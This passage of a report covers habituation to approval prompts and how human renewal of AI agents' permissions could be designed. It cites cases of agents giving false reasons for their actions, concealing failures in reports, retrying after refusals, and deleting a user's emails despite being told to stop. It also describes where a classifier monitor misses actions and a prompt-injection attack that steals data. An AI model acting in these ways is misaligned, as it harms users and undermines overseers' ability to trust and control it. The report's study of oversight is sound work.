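Dragging added a modest delay once people had practised. After 20 dialogs, the typical response took 4.7 seconds with dragging and 2.0 seconds without. For someone who answers 200 prompts a day, that difference would add about nine minutes a day.

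These experiments may overstate how well the more demanding designs work. People who found dragging annoying had an extra reason to look for a way to avoid it, and the changed text offered one. An employee gets no such reward for reading a permission prompt carefully.

### Noticing a fake publisher and installing anyway

Bravo-Lillo's team also tested whether people made better decisions. They asked participants to review online games, one of which was on a site that the researchers secretly ran. There, 2,277 people saw an imitation Windows dialog asking to install software. It named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. The rates below are based on how many people in each group went ahead, and they treat a request from the misspelled publisher as bad. The last column shows how much an approval multiplies the odds that the request was bad.

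| Dialog | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% | 0.96 |
| Yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 69% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Dragging | 64% | 44% | 0.65 |
| Retyping | 68% | 40% | 0.54 |

With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake publisher only slightly more often than the real one, so their approval was almost no evidence that the publisher was real. The other designs made approval better evidence, mostly without a large rise in refusals of the real publisher. A single showing can't establish whether a design will keep working when people see it repeatedly. Yellow text did nearly as well as retyping in this experiment, where people saw the dialog once, but it was almost useless in the experiment with repeated dialogs.

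Forcing people to read a publisher's name doesn't help if they think something else will protect them. In the experiment, 31 people retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the software anyway, and 23 of them could pick out the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who retyped the name and went ahead often explained that they had antivirus software.

A smaller experiment showed that a demanding prompt can discourage approval of harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. People who had to retype the permission refused 93% of the dangerous requests, but also 77% of the harmless ones. With the ordinary dialog, people refused 49% of the dangerous requests and 43% of the harmless ones. Lengthening a forced wait from five seconds to ten raised refusals of dangerous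 requests from 73% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 64% to 76%. The extra five seconds seem to have increased people's general reluctance more than their ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, though most of these groups had fewer than 40 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Giving the approver something to lose

In their main experiment, Busse and colleagues asked 1,236 people to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some groups earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole amount if they accepted a message from "Unknown".

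Wrong choices were about 12 percentage points less common with the smaller payment than with none, and 14 points less common with the larger one. This fits the theory that some people click through because checking isn't worth their effort. However, the researchers excluded 60 people who refused every message, and they don't report how often the rest refused properly signed messages.

Dragging made little difference to people who started with one harmless message. Among those who started with 20, it lowered the rate of wrong choices by about 18 percentage points. Bad messages were also rarer in the groups that started with 20, so dragging may have helped people cope with that rarity as well as with habituation to repeated messages. The whole task took about six minutes on average.

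### Moving the buttons

Designers can move a dialog's buttons so that people can't approve it by always clicking the same spot. José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín Salomón published a study of such dialogs in 2007. *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes a test in detail. He modified an email program so that anyone opening a Word attachment first had to answer questions about it, such as whether they knew the sender. The answers appeared in a different order each time, and the one that opened the attachment stayed inactive for a few seconds.

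Thirteen people played an office worker processing ten emails, first with the program's standard dialogs and then, in a similar scenario, with the new ones. In each set, two attachments were necessary for the job and eight were unjustified risks. Participants refused 21% of the risky attachments with the standard dialogs and 48% with the new ones. The number of necessary attachments they refused rose from zero to one out of 26 (4%). They finished slightly sooner with the new dialogs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

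How much of this improvement came from moving the buttons is unknown, because the new dialogs also asked questions, gave advice and imposed a delay. Everyone used the standard dialogs first, so practice may have helped too. Villamarín Salomón also left out five recruits who had done well with the standard dialogs. Some of the 13 who remained may just have had a careless first round, and would have improved with any dialog.

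He found no sign that the effect wore off, but each person saw only eight risky attachments with the new dialogs, in a session of at most 90 minutes. Random placement should keep people from clicking a familiar spot out of habit, but they can still learn to scan for the word "open", which takes a little longer and requires no thought about the attachment.

### Copying a number from the login screen

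Many companies ask employees to confirm logins on their phones. With a simple "approve" button, an attacker who has stolen a password can keep sending requests until the employee taps the button out of habit or irritation. Number matching prevents this by requiring the employee to enter on her phone a number shown on the login screen.

An employee who gets a request she didn't start can't see the number on the attacker's screen, which she would have to enter to approve the request. If the number has two digits, a blind guess would succeed about once in 100 attempts. The attack would therefore usually fail even if she were barely paying attention, whereas the other designs in this section depend on her noticing a problem.

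An attacker can get around number matching by giving the employee the number, for instance by phoning her and posing as technical support. Number matching also protects only against requests that somebody else started. When the employee logs in herself, the number is in front of her, and she can copy it without checking which service is requesting access or what access it would get.

Number matching is similar to the retyping test, but users copy an arbitrary number instead of the fact they need to judge, which in that test was the publisher's name. Someone about to delete a database would learn more from typing its name than from typing "47", although she could still confidently type the name of the wrong database.

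### A hard stop in two hospitals

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a blocking alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom and other colleagues had published the trial the year before. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

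The researchers assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, when clinicians tried to prescribe either drug to a patient already on the other, the software showed an alert and refused the order. This was a near-hard stop because clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the other group saw no alert. Instead, a pharmacist phoned to warn them, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

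For 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, the same was true for 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the gap, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order later. Some patients needed both drugs, so these percentages also don't measure how often clinicians caught mistakes.

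The university's ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. After about six months, the same board stopped the trial because four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or omitted. Two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that none of the four came to harm. The alerts had involved only 52 patients, so the four made up roughly 1 in 13.

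Strom and Schinnar write that the trial can't settle whether the alert did more good than harm. To find out, someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs and count the bleeds that resulted.

Clinicians also became steadily less likely to respond to the alert as intended after the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end. Habituation to this alert is not an obvious explanation, since the 55 clinicians who triggered it did so only three or four times each on average. They may have carried over habits from other alerts or learned how to bypass this one.

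*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomized evidence only for alerts that interrupt the prescriber. It also cites the treatment delays in Philadelphia as a warning. A hard stop suits an action that is almost never right, or one that can wait while somebody makes a phone call. For other actions, the hospital needs a quick way to bypass the stop, and clinicians may come to use the bypass as automatically as they once clicked "override".

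### Planted tests

Airport X-ray machines can add an image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag, which is called threat image projection. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the machine reveals that the weapon was a test. Supervisors can use the results to measure how often screeners catch weapons, which would be hard with real weapons because they are so rare. The test images also make threats seem more common than they are.

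The threshold model shows why that could matter. A reviewer who has a d′ (a measure of how well she can tell good requests from bad) of 2 and aims to be right as often as possible will catch 0.7% of bad requests when they make up 1 in 1,000. Adding about 110 planted bad requests to every 1,000 real requests would make about 1 in 10 requests appear bad. She would then catch 46% of bad requests, provided she couldn't tell which were planted. She would also refuse about 18 of every 1,000 harmless requests, up from almost none, and have 11% more requests to examine.

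Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiment supports both halves of that prediction. Bursts of frequent targets raised detection, but they also raised false alarms, each of which means opening a bag at an airport.

Planted tests can also carry consequences. Villamarín Salomón built an email program for companies whose security auditors send staff disguised messages, some with attachments they should open and some with attachments they should refuse. An invisible label lets the program recognise these messages and reward a correct decision with praise or a prize. The twelve people who tried it refused more of the unjustified risks than with the ordinary program, without refusing more of the attachments they needed or taking longer. The improvement persisted after several weeks of using only ordinary software. The program also included his questions and shuffled answers, so the improvement can't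 be attributed to the rewards alone.

Staff may learn to recognise the tests. A fictional gun might have unnaturally sharp edges, or the same knife might turn up every few weeks. Suppose a screener catches 95% of the planted weapons because she knows the pictures, but only 30% of real ones. Her supervisor will see an excellent record, even though the tests have taught her to look for the wrong thing. An airport can guard against this by regularly replacing its pictures and occasionally sending someone through with a real but harmless test object.

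A few tests give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a screener catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Supervisors can estimate a whole team's catch rate well before they have enough tests to rank its members.

### Adding a second approver

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before the first nurse gives it. In theory, if each nurse independently catches 80% of errors, together they will catch 96%.

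But each nurse may work less carefully because of the other. The first expects the second to find any mistake, and the second assumes a competent colleague got it right. If both relax until each catches only 50% of mistakes, together they will catch 75%, fewer than one careful nurse would have caught alone, and use twice the staff time.

The way the check is done can also undermine the second nurse's independence. If her colleague holds up a syringe and asks, "Ten milligrams, yes?", she has heard the expected answer before looking at anything. In an independent check, she would work out the dose from the prescription herself before comparing it with the syringe.

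Observations of real checks give reason for caution about relying on a second approver. The radiographers who missed the absent wedge were working in pairs. In Dismukes and Berman's cockpit study, monitoring first officers corrected only 12% of the captain's deviations, though many of these were minor. If one approver caught 80% of errors and a second caught 12% of the rest, together they would catch only about 82%.

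Neither study compared checks by two people with checks by one, so they can't show how much a second check helps. A fairer trial would plant harmless errors and randomly assign staff to check alone, in pairs working together, or in pairs working independently. It would also have to measure delays, since a ward with two nurses on duty can't always spare both.

### Six months of evidence or six minutes

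The near-hard stop has the strongest evidence that it changes what people do at work, from a randomized trial with real patients that lasted about six months. The same trial also provides the strongest evidence of harm. Warnings that change their appearance have the next strongest evidence, because the app-store experiment followed people's decisions on their own phones for three weeks.

Prompts that require dragging, waiting or retyping have been tested in larger randomized experiments, and a replication also found a benefit from dragging. But those experiments measured habituation over minutes, and the replication found that the benefit shrank after only 20 dialogs. The evidence for planted tests is weaker because it comes from laboratory searches and a 12-person email study, although that study did check whether the effect lasted for weeks. Shuffled answers were tested on 13 people in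 one session, and several other changes in that session could explain the result.

Adding a second approver ranks last among the remedies for reflexive approval, because the observations show that people still approve reflexively in pairs. Number matching is hard to rank alongside the others. The way it works protects people against a stranger's login request, but there is no reason to expect it to make them better at judging requests they started themselves.

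A company choosing between these designs would need to know how well dragging or retyping works after several months of daily use. It could randomly assign the design to half its staff and plant a few harmless test requests each month. If the catch rate in that half fell to the level of the other half, staff would be dragging or retyping out of habit, and the design would take nine minutes of each person's day without catching more requests.

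## Would renewed human approval of AI agents keep its meaning?

Someone who oversees AI agents, like a train driver or a prescribing doctor, answers many prompts, rarely finds a reason to refuse, and delays the work whenever she stops to think. In other fields, approvals given under these conditions often carried little information. Agents also bring some difficulties that those fields don't have.

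### How agents differ from trains and alarms

An agent often writes the description that its approver reads, so unlike a vigilance lamp, it can give the person reasons to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents gave reasons for their actions that weren't the real ones, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its classifier so that they can't sway it toward approval. When the company included those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier caught fewer of the actions that went too far.

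Agents' descriptions could also become more persuasive over time. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, the training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes this as a potential feedback loop but offers no direct evidence that it has happened.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent from trying again either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. Suppose an approver catches 80% of bad requests, and an agent makes three different requests that would each lead to the same harmful result. If her decisions are independent, she will refuse all three only about 51% of the time.

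The approver may also be unable to judge the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It argues that people get worse at judging such work as they delegate more of it, because they lose practice. That argument rests partly on self-reports and on research into other kinds of automation, but the concern is reasonable. An approver may do nothing but approve, so she would not get the practice that a train driver gets by driving between prompts.

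Finally, an approver may be responsible for hundreds of agents, whereas a driver has only one train. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", which happens when agents act faster than people can review their actions, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

### A day with 200 agents

If a company ran 200 agents, each with an authorization lease that expired every 15 minutes, its approvers would face 6,400 renewals in an eight-hour day. At 30 seconds each, these would take about 53 hours, the full working day of nearly seven people. Renewing each agent's authorization once a day, at four minutes per renewal, would take about 13 hours, which two people could manage.

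If the company employs two approvers, they have 16 hours between them. The table shows how much time they could spend on each renewal and how long, on average, a permission that turned bad at a random moment would last before anyone had a chance to catch it.

| Lease length | Renewals a day | Time for each | Average wait for the next renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6,400 | 9 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
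| 1 hour | 1,600 | 36 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 400 | 2.4 minutes | 2 hours |
| 8 hours | 200 | 4.8 minutes | 4 hours |

Hourly renewals would give the approvers 36 seconds for each one, about as long as people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* took to judge a single action with its history in front of them. An agent might take hundreds of actions in an hour, so these renewals would still be rushed. If the two approvers insisted on 30 seconds per renewal with 15-minute leases, they would get through only 1,920 of the 6,400 renewals, and the agents would be idle for most of the day. Their manager would probably ask them to hurry before hiring the five more people needed to keep up.

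The longer lease allows more scrutiny, but whether it removes bad permissions sooner depends on why approvers miss them. If an approver has the same independent chance, c, of catching a bad permission at each renewal, and the lease length is L, the permission lasts on average

L × (1/c − 1/2)

Frequent renewals could end a bad permission sooner than infrequent ones, even if people were much less likely to catch it at each renewal. With 15-minute leases and a catch rate of 5%, roughly what Anthropic's testers managed after 50 prompts, a bad permission would last about 4.9 hours. With eight-hour leases and a catch rate of 75%, close to the best result in the experiment with four displays, it would last about 6.7 working hours.

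But that calculation assumes that each 15-minute check is an independent chance to catch the problem, and people often miss the same problem repeatedly, as the radiotherapy staff did. In the extreme case, if every later check had the same outcome as the first, the short lease would end 5% of bad permissions and the long one 75%.

Neither lease protects against harm that takes seconds. An agent can delete a database before the next renewal, even if that is only a few minutes away. Renewals are useful against slow or repeated harm, such as when an agent copies a few customer records to the wrong folder every hour.

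### Approving every action

Someone who approves each action sees a specific request, with real names and amounts, while they can still refuse it. In the experiment with a simulated assistant, people who decided every action stopped more overreach than those who relied partly on a language model or on their own standing rules. Many people seem to want this control. Participants who could write standing rules set 114 of 140 to "ask", according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to its classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

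Few people keep reviewing each action an agent takes, and many avoid it altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval by users was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed. If a company requires approval for every action, its programmers may stop reviewing them. The approach suits an agent that takes a handful of serious actions a day, provided that software makes the agent wait for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

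### Approving plans and exceptions

An approver reviewing a plan judges it against what she wants the agent to do, which she knows well. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, and reading one plan takes much less time than answering a day of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that major agent platforms have moved beyond simple approve-or-reject prompts. Its examples include reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting agents partway through a task.

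A well-timed check can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that people who spotted an agent's mistake usually went back through its steps, corrected the error and had the agent redo everything after it. They built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total expected time, balancing the time spent checking correct steps against the work that must be redone when a mistake is caught late. In a trial with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. However, the model assumes that redoing the work repairs the mistake, which isn't true if, for example, the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger.

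The main objection to approving plans is that an approved plan leaves a lot open. "Reconcile the invoices" could cover hundreds of actions, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task. Someone or something has to notice this, and people can't do it by watching 200 agents at once.

### Letting automated review decide

Anthropic has handed most of this checking to a classifier. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions in August 2026 and said in October that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

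The case for this is strong. The classifier caught far more planted commands than the 1,053 testers did, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. That result is due more to the models than to the classifier, though, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded without any permission checks.

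Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When the company examined real dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This mistake removes the grounds for referring the case to a person.

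Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. He also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop, in which a software package tells the agent to download some files before running its tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone hijacked the agents.

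Sending the hard cases to people can catch only some of the violations a monitor fails to flag. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* can return "unknown" when it lacks evidence. In a test with 120 scripted violations, it flagged 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. A person reviewing the unknown cases could catch those six but would not see the seven that the monitor missed.

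The person approving requests would also see many harmless ones. The monitor returned "unknown" for two of 120 harmless cases. If the same rates applied to 100,000 actions, 100 of them bad, the monitor would refer about five bad actions and 1,665 harmless ones to her, so one in every 334 referrals would be bad. That is about three times the original rate of one in 1,000, but still low enough that she could start approving requests out of habit. The estimate is based on only eight "unknown" results, so the true figure could be very different.

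### Renewing only to prove that someone is there

A company could instead use renewal only to confirm that someone is present and able to stop the agents. One person could do this for all 200 agents with a single press every 15 minutes, or 32 presses a day. The agents would then stop if their supervisor went home or left the company. Habit would do less damage here, because nobody would rely on the press as a judgement of the agents' work.

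The supervisor still has to know when to stop the agents, and like the driver at Seddon, she could keep responding to prompts without noticing that anything was wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail with AI agents, especially when an agent has already done something irreversible. An executive who sees regular button presses in a log could easily assume that someone had checked the work, so the company would have to record the presses only as proof that someone was present.

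For a company with 200 agents, automated review is best for routine actions, because people can't examine them all and the classifier has outperformed people who tried. People should approve the few actions that could do serious harm, such as changes to live systems. Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck reports that Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. People can then decide at less frequent renewals whether each agent should keep its permissions.

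### The legal duty and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants. Many agents fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and how it is used. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

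Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to monitor and understand the system, so pressing a button to prove presence would not be enough on its own. It doesn't require anyone to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

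These duties were to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

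Rules of this kind may not work even once they apply. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies and identified two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Second, officials who trust this oversight to make a faulty algorithm safe may adopt the algorithm when they shouldn't, and then blame front-line staff for the harm.

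Article 14 is open to the same criticism. Under it, overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters because a provider can design a clear display, but the organisation usually decides how many cases each person must review.

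Green's evidence mostly concerns algorithms that advise officials about individual people, such as by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Approving an agent's actions is a different task, and better displays have helped people do it in short experiments. Green also mentions a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These exceptions are consistent with Green's proposed remedy, which would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before adopting it. A company could apply a similar standard by not counting approvals as a safeguard until it has measured how many bad requests its approvers catch.

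### A design for renewals

The table shows how the company with 200 agents could arrange its renewals if the agents handled invoices. "Tested" means researchers have tried the element with AI agents or with people judging the agents' actions. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from other fields, simulations or calculations. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and the numbers are illustrative.

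| Element | For the 200 agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | No agent can pay a new supplier or delete the accounts database | Tested |
| Expiry by time and scope | The lease ends after one working day, 50 payments or a change of task | Inferred |
| Record of actions | Separate software lists what the agent has done since the last renewal | Tested, in short sessions |
| Question about the record | The approver must name the new recipients of invoice data | Untested |
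| Measured catch rate | Each approver gets two planted bad records a day | Inferred |
| Cap on load | Nobody handles more than 40 renewals a day | Inferred |
| Safe stop | The agent completes or reverses its current step, then loses access | Untested |

Hard limits come first because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested its monitor as a gate on two small language models. The gate blocked any action that broke the user's policy or that the monitor couldn't assess. Out of 240 runs where the agents encountered malicious content, harmful actions went ahead in 13 with the gate and 110 without it. The agents still completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks with the gate, compared with 214 without it.

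A limit is weaker if it depends on software recognising what an action does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a language model sorted tools into categories so that "never" rules could block them, but the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Withholding access is more reliable, because an agent without the database password can't use it, however harmless its request looks.

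A lease that ends by scope as well as time stops an unusually busy agent sooner. If an agent normally makes ten payments a day and reaches 50 by 10 a.m., it should lose its permission then instead of at 5 p.m. A change of task should end the lease too, much as Chrome ends an override when it sees a newly valid certificate. Zhou and colleagues tested the timing of checks, but they measured speed and preference, so their trial doesn't show which lease length leads people to refuse the most bad permissions.

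The record has to come from software that observes the agent's actions, because the agent's own account may be wrong. It should also quote the user's original instructions. In the experiment with four displays, people who got a record and a statement of its consequences answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for those who got a conventional prompt. They also rated the work more demanding (43 out of 100 versus 27).

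Those workflows had at most 12 steps, and a day's record could have hundreds, so the software would have to group related actions and put the unusual ones first. The approver would then depend on how the software made those choices. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead her, and recommend a study that deliberately shows people incorrect summaries. When some events were missing from the record, the monitor detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with a complete record. The software should therefore mark missing information clearly, so that the approver doesn't mistake a gap for a period with little activity.

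Asking approvers a question about the record is meant to stop them from renewing by reflex. The answer should change from day to day and bear on the decision. For example, approvers could be asked which new recipients received invoice data. The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which people retyped a software publisher's name, which helped some of them but not all. An approver could also get around the check by pasting the record into a chatbot and copying out the answer. The company would need to plant test cases to find out whether approvers who answer correctly also make good decisions.

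Those tests would measure each approver's catch rate, the share of planted errors they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving people a break, a different task or retraining if they miss planted errors. Two tests a day would add up to 40 in a month of 20 working days. An approver who caught 32 would probably have a true catch rate between 64% and 91%, and an estimate that precise is enough to reveal someone who approves everything. The company would also have to track the share of legitimate requests she refuses. The same paper warns that employers could use such data for surveillance or to judge staff performance, which would encourage people to work for the score.

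A cap on load spreads the same work among more people. At four minutes each, 200 renewals a day take about 13 hours in total whether two people do them or five, but five people sharing them equally spend only 2 hours and 40 minutes each. Turan's simulation supports a cap, but its rate of reviewer fatigue is an assumption, so the company should set the cap by measuring how many renewals its own reviewers handle before they start to miss planted tests. When everyone has reached the cap, the remaining agents should wait, because renewing them automatically would hide the shortage of approvers.

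If nobody answers a renewal request, the agent may need time to stop safely, because stopping halfway through moving records between databases could leave both copies incomplete. It should finish or reverse its current step, save its work and then lose its access. A strict time limit should apply in case the step never ends. The company should also stagger the expiry times so that one approver's sick day doesn't stop all 200 agents at once, and test the shutdown process on copies of its data before relying on it.
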